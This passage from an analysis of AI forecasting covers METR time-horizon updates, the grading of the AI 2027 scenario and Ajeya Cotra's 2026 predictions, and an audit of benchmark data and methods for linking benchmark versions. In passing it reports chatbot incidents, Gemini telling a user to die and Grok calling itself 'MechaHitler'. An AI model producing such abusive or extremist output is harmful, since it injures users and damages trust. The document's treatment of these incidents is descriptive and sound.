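> The resolver will use version 1.1 unless METR has published a newer suite by the deadline. In that case, the resolver will use the newer suite if METR has used it to measure every record-setting model in the 12-month window. If METR has not, the resolver will annul the question. The resolver will also publish the doubling time on version 1.1 if there is enough data to calculate it.

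This would prevent anyone from mixing horizons from two suites in one trend line, and would let readers see how much of the result came from changing the tasks.

### The November update and the year-end result

METR released its next update on 20 November 2026, six weeks before the deadline. In the second half of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

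METR also tested work that depends on judgement. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like this to remain difficult to establish.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same article gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. This is about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown predicted in the LessWrong post for 2026 or 2027 has not yet appeared.

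These figures come second-hand, and the press coverage mixes up some of the trends. Both Faisal and Newsroom America say the doubling time in METR's original chart was about four months, but the chart showed about seven.

A doubling time of 3.6 months would put the result in the 3.5–4 range, which traders gave a 17% chance in March. But METR may have calculated that figure over a different period from the survey's 12-month window. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, so if a new record-setting model comes out in December 2026, Opus 4.5 will drop out of the window and the trend line will start from a later model. Lifland may also include models released in 2026 that METR measures only after the deadline.

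Lifland will first have to decide whether the November suite is a clear successor. The longer tasks support this because they address the problem that made version 1.1 unreliable. The open-ended tasks make it harder to argue that old and new tasks of the same length are comparably difficult, especially where the human times are estimates. Unlike the rule for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the METR clause has no provision for declaring the question ambiguous. If he rejects the new suite, he would have to use version 1.1 under a literal reading of the clause. In August 2026, METR's results page listed no version 1.1 result newer than the one for an early Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, and had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

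## Scenario and verbal forecasts in AI 2027 and Ajeya Cotra's list for 2026

Most of the tests covered so far measure programming, mathematics or other work on a computer. Forecasters who want to predict anything else usually have to describe it in words. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, listed tasks for 2026, such as planning a child's birthday party, and gave each a probability. Both forecasts are public and dated, but it is often unclear whether they came true.

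### How AI 2027's authors graded it

AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", although this meant describing just one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. They had already thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story, so a delay of a year or two wouldn't refute their actual forecast, though individual statements in the story can still be wrong.

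In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's statements about 2025. For 15 numerical predictions it estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after six months, which is a pace of roughly a third. Its annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

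The project's headline figure was 65%. It averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Without categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The project preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers a less central sign of AI progress. The reason is sensible, but the project published it together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have made the same choice if using categories had given the higher figure.

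The choice affects when the rapid takeoff would begin. In the scenario, it begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, in December 2027. At 84%, it would begin after 25 months, in May 2027.

The AI Futures Project had to estimate some of the outcomes against which it graded AI 2027's predictions. One was how much AI speeds up AI research. After AI 2027 came out, a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed software developers down, and the project lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. One author told a reader of the project's blog that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. The project also had to guess the size of the largest training run, because companies keep it secret.

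The project commented on the remaining text passage by passage and found most of it on pace. Some verdicts are easy to accept. In the story, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito but then struggle to find users, and OpenAI did advertise an agent by showing it booking a trip. Others were more generous. In the story, coding agents take instructions through the messaging apps Slack and Teams, and the project accepted the "spirit" of this prediction even though it didn't think the practice had been especially common. It also admitted that a passage about training models to follow a written specification was already true in April 2025.

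The AI Futures Project's post on LessWrong gave no verdict on whether a model's honesty is deep or shallow. One reader objected that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. Another asked what "frequently" meant in the prediction that companies would frequently update their models. That reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly retraining.

Even a definition written in advance didn't always settle whether a forecast had come true. AI 2027 said there would no longer be incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, and a footnote limited this to behavior that users had not encouraged. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly on its own. The project called this a "potential counterexample" but didn't decide whether it counted.

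In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because they had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which removed the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. They now considered public concern about AI their biggest error, and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of it.

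Three months later the story looked too slow by another measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had put the chance of a speedup this large below 4%.

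### The curve that the model did not produce

The story came with a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". The model extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In one version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

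titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the public code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026.

titotal, a computational physicist, also compared the code with a graph that the authors had been sharing as evidence that new AI models were on AI 2027's trend. The code contained no trace of the graph. The caption on one version put the reduction at 15% per doubling, which would shorten the 45 months to 30. After titotal asked about it, Eli Lifland plotted real runs of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

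This error later had a large effect on the grading. The same measured progress on time horizons ran at 0.66 times the pace of the curve first shown, but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory among the model's real runs. The first figure is the fairer grade for what readers saw in April 2025, while the second is a better test of the model. However, the authors chose the central trajectory afterwards, so matching it deserves less credit than matching a curve published in advance.

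The write-up presented at length a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Because the code was public, titotal could also see that the simulation never used this curve and relied on the authors' own estimates instead. At first titotal called this a falsehood, but then found the estimates in a table and apologized.

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, fixing the problems the two critics had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors still reject most of titotal's criticism, but readers found these errors long before 2027, which they could not have done from the story alone.

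### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra published her list on 14 January 2026. For each of five areas, it gives one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December, and a harder one at about 20%. Where the computing budget was unclear, she imagined spending about as much as a person would charge for the task. She expected some tasks to be hard to test directly, and for those she would rely on friends who understood AI well.

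Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, scored the list in August, five months early.

| Area | Task at about 80% | Verdict in August | Task at about 20% | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
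| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video with two characters | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a named classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

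The Olympiad forecast was the easiest to settle. People other than Cotra wrote the exam, set its date and decided how to mark it, and in July several AI systems scored the full 42 points. Cotra hadn't said how to decide which problem was hardest, but this didn't affect the result because those systems solved every problem.

The Pokémon verdict needed more interpretation. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, finished one of the games in June after about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to a ten-year-old's time. She added that it had probably used much less computation than a child's brain would. The January wording didn't specify whether "as well as" referred to hours or computation. The case for "done" is stronger if the measure is computation, which Cotra introduced after seeing the result.

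The forecast about a child's party was harder to check because it was about what AI *could* do, and apparently nobody had documented a real attempt. Cotra suspected that an agent might manage it with more effort and money than such a party would justify. Her 10% forecast for near-full automation of AI research is hard to check for a similar reason. It comes true if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a precise threshold that no company is likely to test.

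People disagreed about whether Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper covered the writing as well as the mathematics. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with computer-checked proofs, but several people on X doubted that agents could explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra replied on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so the prediction felt "beaten in spirit". According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September, although formal validation could take several years and wouldn't show whether an AI can write the paper.

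The two unclear verdicts could change the list's score considerably. Suppose someone makes the four-minute video by December and Cotra's other verdicts stand. If the party counts as done and the paper doesn't, all ten forecasts were on the right side of 50%, with an average Brier score of 0.04. If the paper counts and the party doesn't, only eight were, and the score is 0.16. A forecaster whose 80% and 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated would also average 0.16 in the long run, since two in ten should fall on the wrong side. Whether Cotra looks too cautious or about right therefore depends on the disputed cases, though ten tasks are too few to prove either.

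The wording of the standard for Slay the Spire 2 also changed. In January it was "a top player". The August post quotes it as a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", perhaps from a longer document that the post links to. The difference didn't matter in August, because the agents Cotra found had lost all 21 of their runs at a slightly raised difficulty, but it could matter for a stronger agent.

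Cotra estimated, from an overall impression rather than a calculation, that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### Who grades whom

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to Fable and to Sol, an OpenAI model, and published both conversations. Fable was more generous than Sol about the party, judging that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. Fable also initially counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Some of the evidence concerned Fable's own performance, so it was not an independent judge. Cotra made the final decisions about her own forecasts.

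The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions, but under stricter rules. It makes about ten predictions a year, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later it marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and publishes a short justification. The report says it never edits a prediction's wording or quietly revises a verdict. Of 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials earn half credit.

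Graders have the most discretion when they mark predictions as partially correct, and the authors advise readers to treat these grades with suspicion. Only eight of the first 59 predictions received partial grades, but five of the ten from 2025 did. The success rate for 2025 is 20% if partials get no credit and 45% if they get half credit. The predictions also have no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether a 48% success rate is good. It might be, since many of the predictions were about unusual events.

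The State of AI Report grades late predictions more strictly than the AI Futures Project does. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. A year later it marked this as a miss, although it says later events have made that verdict out of date. Under AI 2027's method, the same result would have counted as progress somewhat slower than predicted. Measuring pace gives information about a trend, but it lets a forecaster avoid ever being plainly wrong.

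Other writers can also repeat the grades forecasters give themselves. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, citing its authors' own figure of 70–90%. He also made one comparison himself, of revenue. In the story, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Outsiders have graded similar work. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* scores Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, on correctness (0 to 2 points) and difficulty (1 to 5). A difficulty score would have helped in grading the parts of AI 2027 that were already true. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the future of AI, marks claims as "open" if their deadlines have not passed and does not count revenue as a success despite favorable headlines.

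### Repairing forecasts made in words

Verbal forecasts have advantages that justify some of this trouble. No benchmark measures whether an agent can deal with caterers and guests for months, or whether people will trust it to. A wedding will remain a useful test after today's benchmarks are out of date. The AI Futures Project regretted that AI 2027 contained almost no forecasts for the benchmarks it now considers most important, which didn't exist when it wrote the story. Kokotajlo argues, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that people talk past each other when they use abstractions such as "fast takeoff", and that comparing concrete stories can clear up the confusion.

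Outside judges would remove the conflict of interest, but they would still have to decide what "frequently" means. Examples of what passes and what fails would help more with that. If Cotra had written "a correct proof that a mathematician has to write up is a fail", readers would have had little to argue about. A forecast for 2026 would also need named editors to judge the paper, because journals can take more than a year to review one.

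Examples can't settle whether an agent could organize a party if nobody tries. The forecaster would have to arrange a trial, for instance with this invented rule:

> By 1 December 2026, a named parents' group will have given an AI agent its own email account and $500 per party to organize ten birthday parties for about 20 guests each. A party succeeds if it takes place on the agreed date with suitable food for every guest, and the parents do nothing except answer questions and approve payments. The forecast comes true if at least eight parties succeed. A party with balloons in the wrong color still succeeds, but not one where a parent has to phone the bakery because the agent forgot the cake.

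A trial of ten parties would cost far less than the human work behind METR's time horizons, but a scenario like AI 2027 makes too many claims for its authors to arrange a trial of each. They could instead mark perhaps 20 sentences as predictions on the day they publish, attach a probability and a few examples to each, and name an outsider to grade them, leaving the rest as a story.

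## A 2026 audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts

In 2026 Fabricio Costa planned to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, using the relationship between models' training compute and their test results. The public data could not support this without strong assumptions, so he audited the data instead. Even with clear criteria and a deadline, a forecast based on a trend needs past results that are comparable with one another.

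### What Costa froze

The audit covers 62 AI systems and stops at 12 August 2026. Of these systems, 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model, and 27 are closed. Costa recorded 12 benchmark versions, 27 sources and 144 dated events. The events are 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections and field experiments. Each correction has its own dated entry, so readers can tell which results came before it. The package includes a copy of METR's results, in case METR changed them later, and the scripts that rebuild the figures.

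Costa chose most of the systems because the planned forecast needed them and added others for their historical importance. The package lists four known systems that are missing. The percentages below therefore describe this sample, not all AI models.

### Seven systems with both measurements

The planned forecast needed systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Costa's totals give this breakdown:

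| | METR horizon | No METR horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | 7 | 36 |
| No compute estimate | 19 | 0 |

Every system had at least one of the two measurements, but only seven had both. None of the closed systems from 2026 had a compute estimate, so a trend based on these seven would leave out the newest models. Costa also could not treat the gaps as random, because they depend largely on what companies choose to disclose.

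None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon, which may be partly because Costa used only version 1.1 results. According to its update log, METR published horizons for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and other open-weight models in 2025. METR did not remeasure most older models on version 1.1. Including the version 1.0 results might have filled some gaps but would have mixed two scales.

Pimpale and colleagues worked around the shortage of compute data by using release dates instead. That works as long as progress continues at its usual pace, but a trend in release dates can't show what would happen if companies stopped increasing training compute.

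### Fifty-two results from one programme

Excluding model releases, the record contains 71 quantitative results, and 52 of them (73.2%) come from METR's version 1.1. Costa measured this concentration by adding up the squares of each source's share, which gave 0.542. Although 16 sources contributed, the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources (1 divided by 0.542).

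The 52 results are apparently two for each of 26 models, the 50% and 80% time horizons, which METR calculates from the same fitted curve. The 73.2% therefore overstates how much separate evidence METR contributed. If each model counted once, METR would supply 26 of 45 results, or 58%, which is still more than half.

When most results come from one programme, one mistake can affect them all, as METR's curve-fitting error did until the correction in March 2026. Finding the same figure on another website may not confirm it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures directly from METR, so agreement between the two isn't a replication.

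Forecasters rely heavily on these figures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and notes that the audit was possible because METR documents its changes and failures so well. The problem is that no other organisation has a similar long-running series for comparison.

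### Converting horizons between versions

Linking means placing scores from two benchmark versions on one scale, and the systems or questions common to both are called anchors. Costa linked versions through shared systems, using the regression

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon.$$

*Y* is a system's score on each version, *g* is the scale the analyst chooses, and ε is the error. Costa used base-2 logarithms for time horizons, so one unit is a doubling. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same number, so the doubling time stays the same. If β is more than 1, the new version stretches the scale, so growth looks faster.

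Across seven systems, the slope from version 1.0 to version 1.1 was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 165 days on the old version becomes 137 days on the new one.

This could matter for a forecast that Cotra made on 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR released version 1.1. She expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, so she was predicting roughly fivefold growth. With Costa's slope, this becomes

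$$4.98^{1.206} \approx 6.9$$

times on version 1.1. The same model's horizon on that version was 5 hours 20 minutes, so the equivalent forecast is about 37 hours. With a slope of 1 it would be 27 hours, and with the upper end of Costa's interval, 50.

The slope is less certain than its interval suggests. METR's January announcement gives horizons on both versions for seven models, and a line fitted to those figures has a slope of 1.26. Costa got a lower slope, probably because METR corrected an error in March. According to METR (2026), the error had raised strong models' horizons and tended to lower those of weak models. Correcting it therefore made the line flatter.

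Two of the seven models are the 2023 versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell sharply in the revision. Without them, the slope of the January figures is 1.03, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5. Costa left out one system at a time and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, but at least one GPT-4 model always remained. For a forecast about recent models, such as Cotra's, a simple shift is about as plausible as Costa's slope.

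GPT-4's horizon may have changed so much because it lies in the range where Fithian found longer tasks barely harder for AI. In that range, a small change in measured ability can change the horizon a lot.

The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, although their confidence intervals are wide. Errors in the old horizons usually flatten a fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper than 1.206. Costa acknowledges this and would have preferred a method that allows for errors in both versions.

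### A slope that depends on the scale

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with different questions and answer options. Costa compared six systems with scores on both, and the slope ranged from about 1 to almost 2, depending on the scale.

Suppose a model improves from 80% to 90% on the old test. Its odds of answering correctly rise from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. If its odds on the harder test rise by the same factor, from 1.5:1 to 3.375:1, its score there rises from 60% to 77.1%. The table compares these invented results on four scales.

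| Scale | Gain on old test | Gain on harder test | Slope in this example | Costa's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 17.1 | 1.71 | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.118 | 0.251 | 2.13 | 1.984 |
| Logit (logarithm of the odds) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.00 | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the bell curve) | 0.440 | 0.490 | 1.11 | 1.043 |

From the same scores, an analyst who uses logits would conclude that the harder test only shifts the scale, while one who uses percentage points would conclude that it also stretches the scale.

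The choice of link function matters most for models outside the observed range. For a model that scored 50% on the old test, a straight line fitted to the invented percentage scores predicts 8.6% on the harder test, while the logit link predicts 27%. Logit and probit are more natural for percentages because they can't predict a score below 0% or above 100%, but Costa warns that this doesn't make either one the only correct choice.

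*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that this problem affects almost any claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down. Settling such a claim requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability, but benchmarks generally show only which of two systems did better. A forecast of a particular score avoids the problem as long as nobody has to convert the score into another measure.

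### Why two dozen shared systems are needed

Costa's six or seven shared systems are enough to detect a slope that differs from 1 by about 0.25, but not one that differs by 0.10. The interval for the METR slope implies a standard error of about 0.072. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true slope of 1.10, at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs a standard error of about 0.0345. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of systems, so the number needed is

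$$7 \times \left(\frac{0.072}{0.0345}\right)^2 \approx 30.$$

Costa's more exact calculation gives 31 systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU one. Both figures hold if the new systems' scores are as noisy and as widely spread as those of the old ones. Doubling the spread would cut the number of systems needed to about a quarter, so it helps to choose anchors with very high and very low scores.

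The small sample also limits what anyone can conclude from the MMLU comparison. On the logit scale, the slope of 0.976 is very close to 1, but its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the data are compatible with both a simple shift and a fairly large stretch.

Getting 31 shared systems is difficult when companies withdraw old models. Costa suggests repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which evaluators can keep. METR would also need a host that runs each model reliably without storing METR's private tasks. Even then, the panel might not include models as strong as the best closed ones, which matter most in many forecasts.

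Someone will need to repeat this work for METR's newest suite. Kinniment and colleagues published their update in November 2026, three months after Costa's cutoff, so the slope of 1.206 doesn't apply to it.

### Linking through shared questions

Instead of shared systems, analysts can use shared questions as anchors. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, use a method from educational testing called fixed-parameter calibration:

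1. Test a group of reference models on the first dataset and estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.
2. Choose a varied set of anchor questions and fix these estimates.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its questions' properties without changing the old anchors.
4. Test later models on the anchors only, and use the results to predict their scores on the full datasets.

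Re-estimating everything whenever a dataset arrives would change the old models' ability scores, which would complicate forecasts already made. Fixed anchors keep those scores on the same scale.

Habba and colleagues tested the method on existing results from 395 models and six datasets, adding the datasets in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by an average of 2–3 percentage points. The method needed roughly 100 reference models for reliable results on these datasets, though 25 were enough on a second suite made from MMLU's subjects. These were ordinary question-and-answer tests, and it may work less well for agents, which use tools and can fail in many more ways.

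METR's two versions share 102 unchanged tasks, which could link them better than seven models could. An analyst would still have to account for the change in testing software, and METR has tested far fewer models than Habba and colleagues had.

Anchors become less useful as models outgrow them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) explains that a model outside the reference group's range may have too few anchors near its level for a precise estimate. The paper's method generates new questions at that level and places them on the old scale.

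Any score converted with a link should also reflect the link's uncertainty. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) does this by repeating the link for many plausible estimates of the questions' properties. A similar method would convert Cotra's forecast into a range of hours instead of a single figure.

All these methods need results for individual questions, which many evaluators don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should. These results would also help outsiders find faulty questions.

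### Six items and a forecast for 2028

When only average scores are available, analysts can still link whole benchmarks through the models that took them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\bigr),$$

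where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve, and σ is the S-shaped function from earlier sections. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* doesn't change the predicted scores, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models had been improving by 0.55 a year, and the researchers extended this trend to forecast a score of around 4.4 by October 2028.

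Costa wants every forecast to come with six items. The table compares them with what Ho and colleagues published.

| Costa's item | The forecast for 2028 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The target, the population and the exact quantity to estimate | A formula for the capability of the best models, but no clear meaning for a score of 4.4 | Partly |
| The benchmark, its version, changes to its questions, and the linking function | A complete linking formula, but no rule for benchmarks that change or arrive before 2028 | Partly |
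| The exact model, scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget | Consistent setups in Epoch AI's own tests, but not in the scores from elsewhere | No |
| The joint observations behind the trend, and a model of the missing data | 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores, with no model of why the rest are missing | Partly |
| The sources, their dependence on one another, and independent replications | Public code and a description of the sources, but no adjustment for dependence | Partly |
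| A frozen backtest, scored by a proper rule or by how often its intervals contain the result | A backtest from September 2024, without a score | Partly |

Ho and colleagues made the backtest demanding by choosing a cutoff just before reasoning models arrived, and the trend slightly underestimated the following year's progress. But they already knew what had happened, and one backtest can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

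The forecast's figures are also inconsistent. The forecast gives a score of 4.4, but three years of growth at 0.55 a year would raise GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 4.30. The forecast chart's caption gives an increase of 1.8, which would bring the score to 4.45. Under the paper's conversion to time horizons, a score 0.1 higher means a horizon about 45% longer.

Costa's list is useful for finding gaps like these, but it is one person's proposal, and Costa offers no evidence that forecasts with all six items are more accurate. The list also omits a resolver and a timestamp. By October 2028, Epoch AI will probably have added benchmarks and refitted the scale, which could change the scores of existing models. Someone will have to decide whether the forecast refers to the old fit or the new one, and the list doesn't require the forecaster to name that person.
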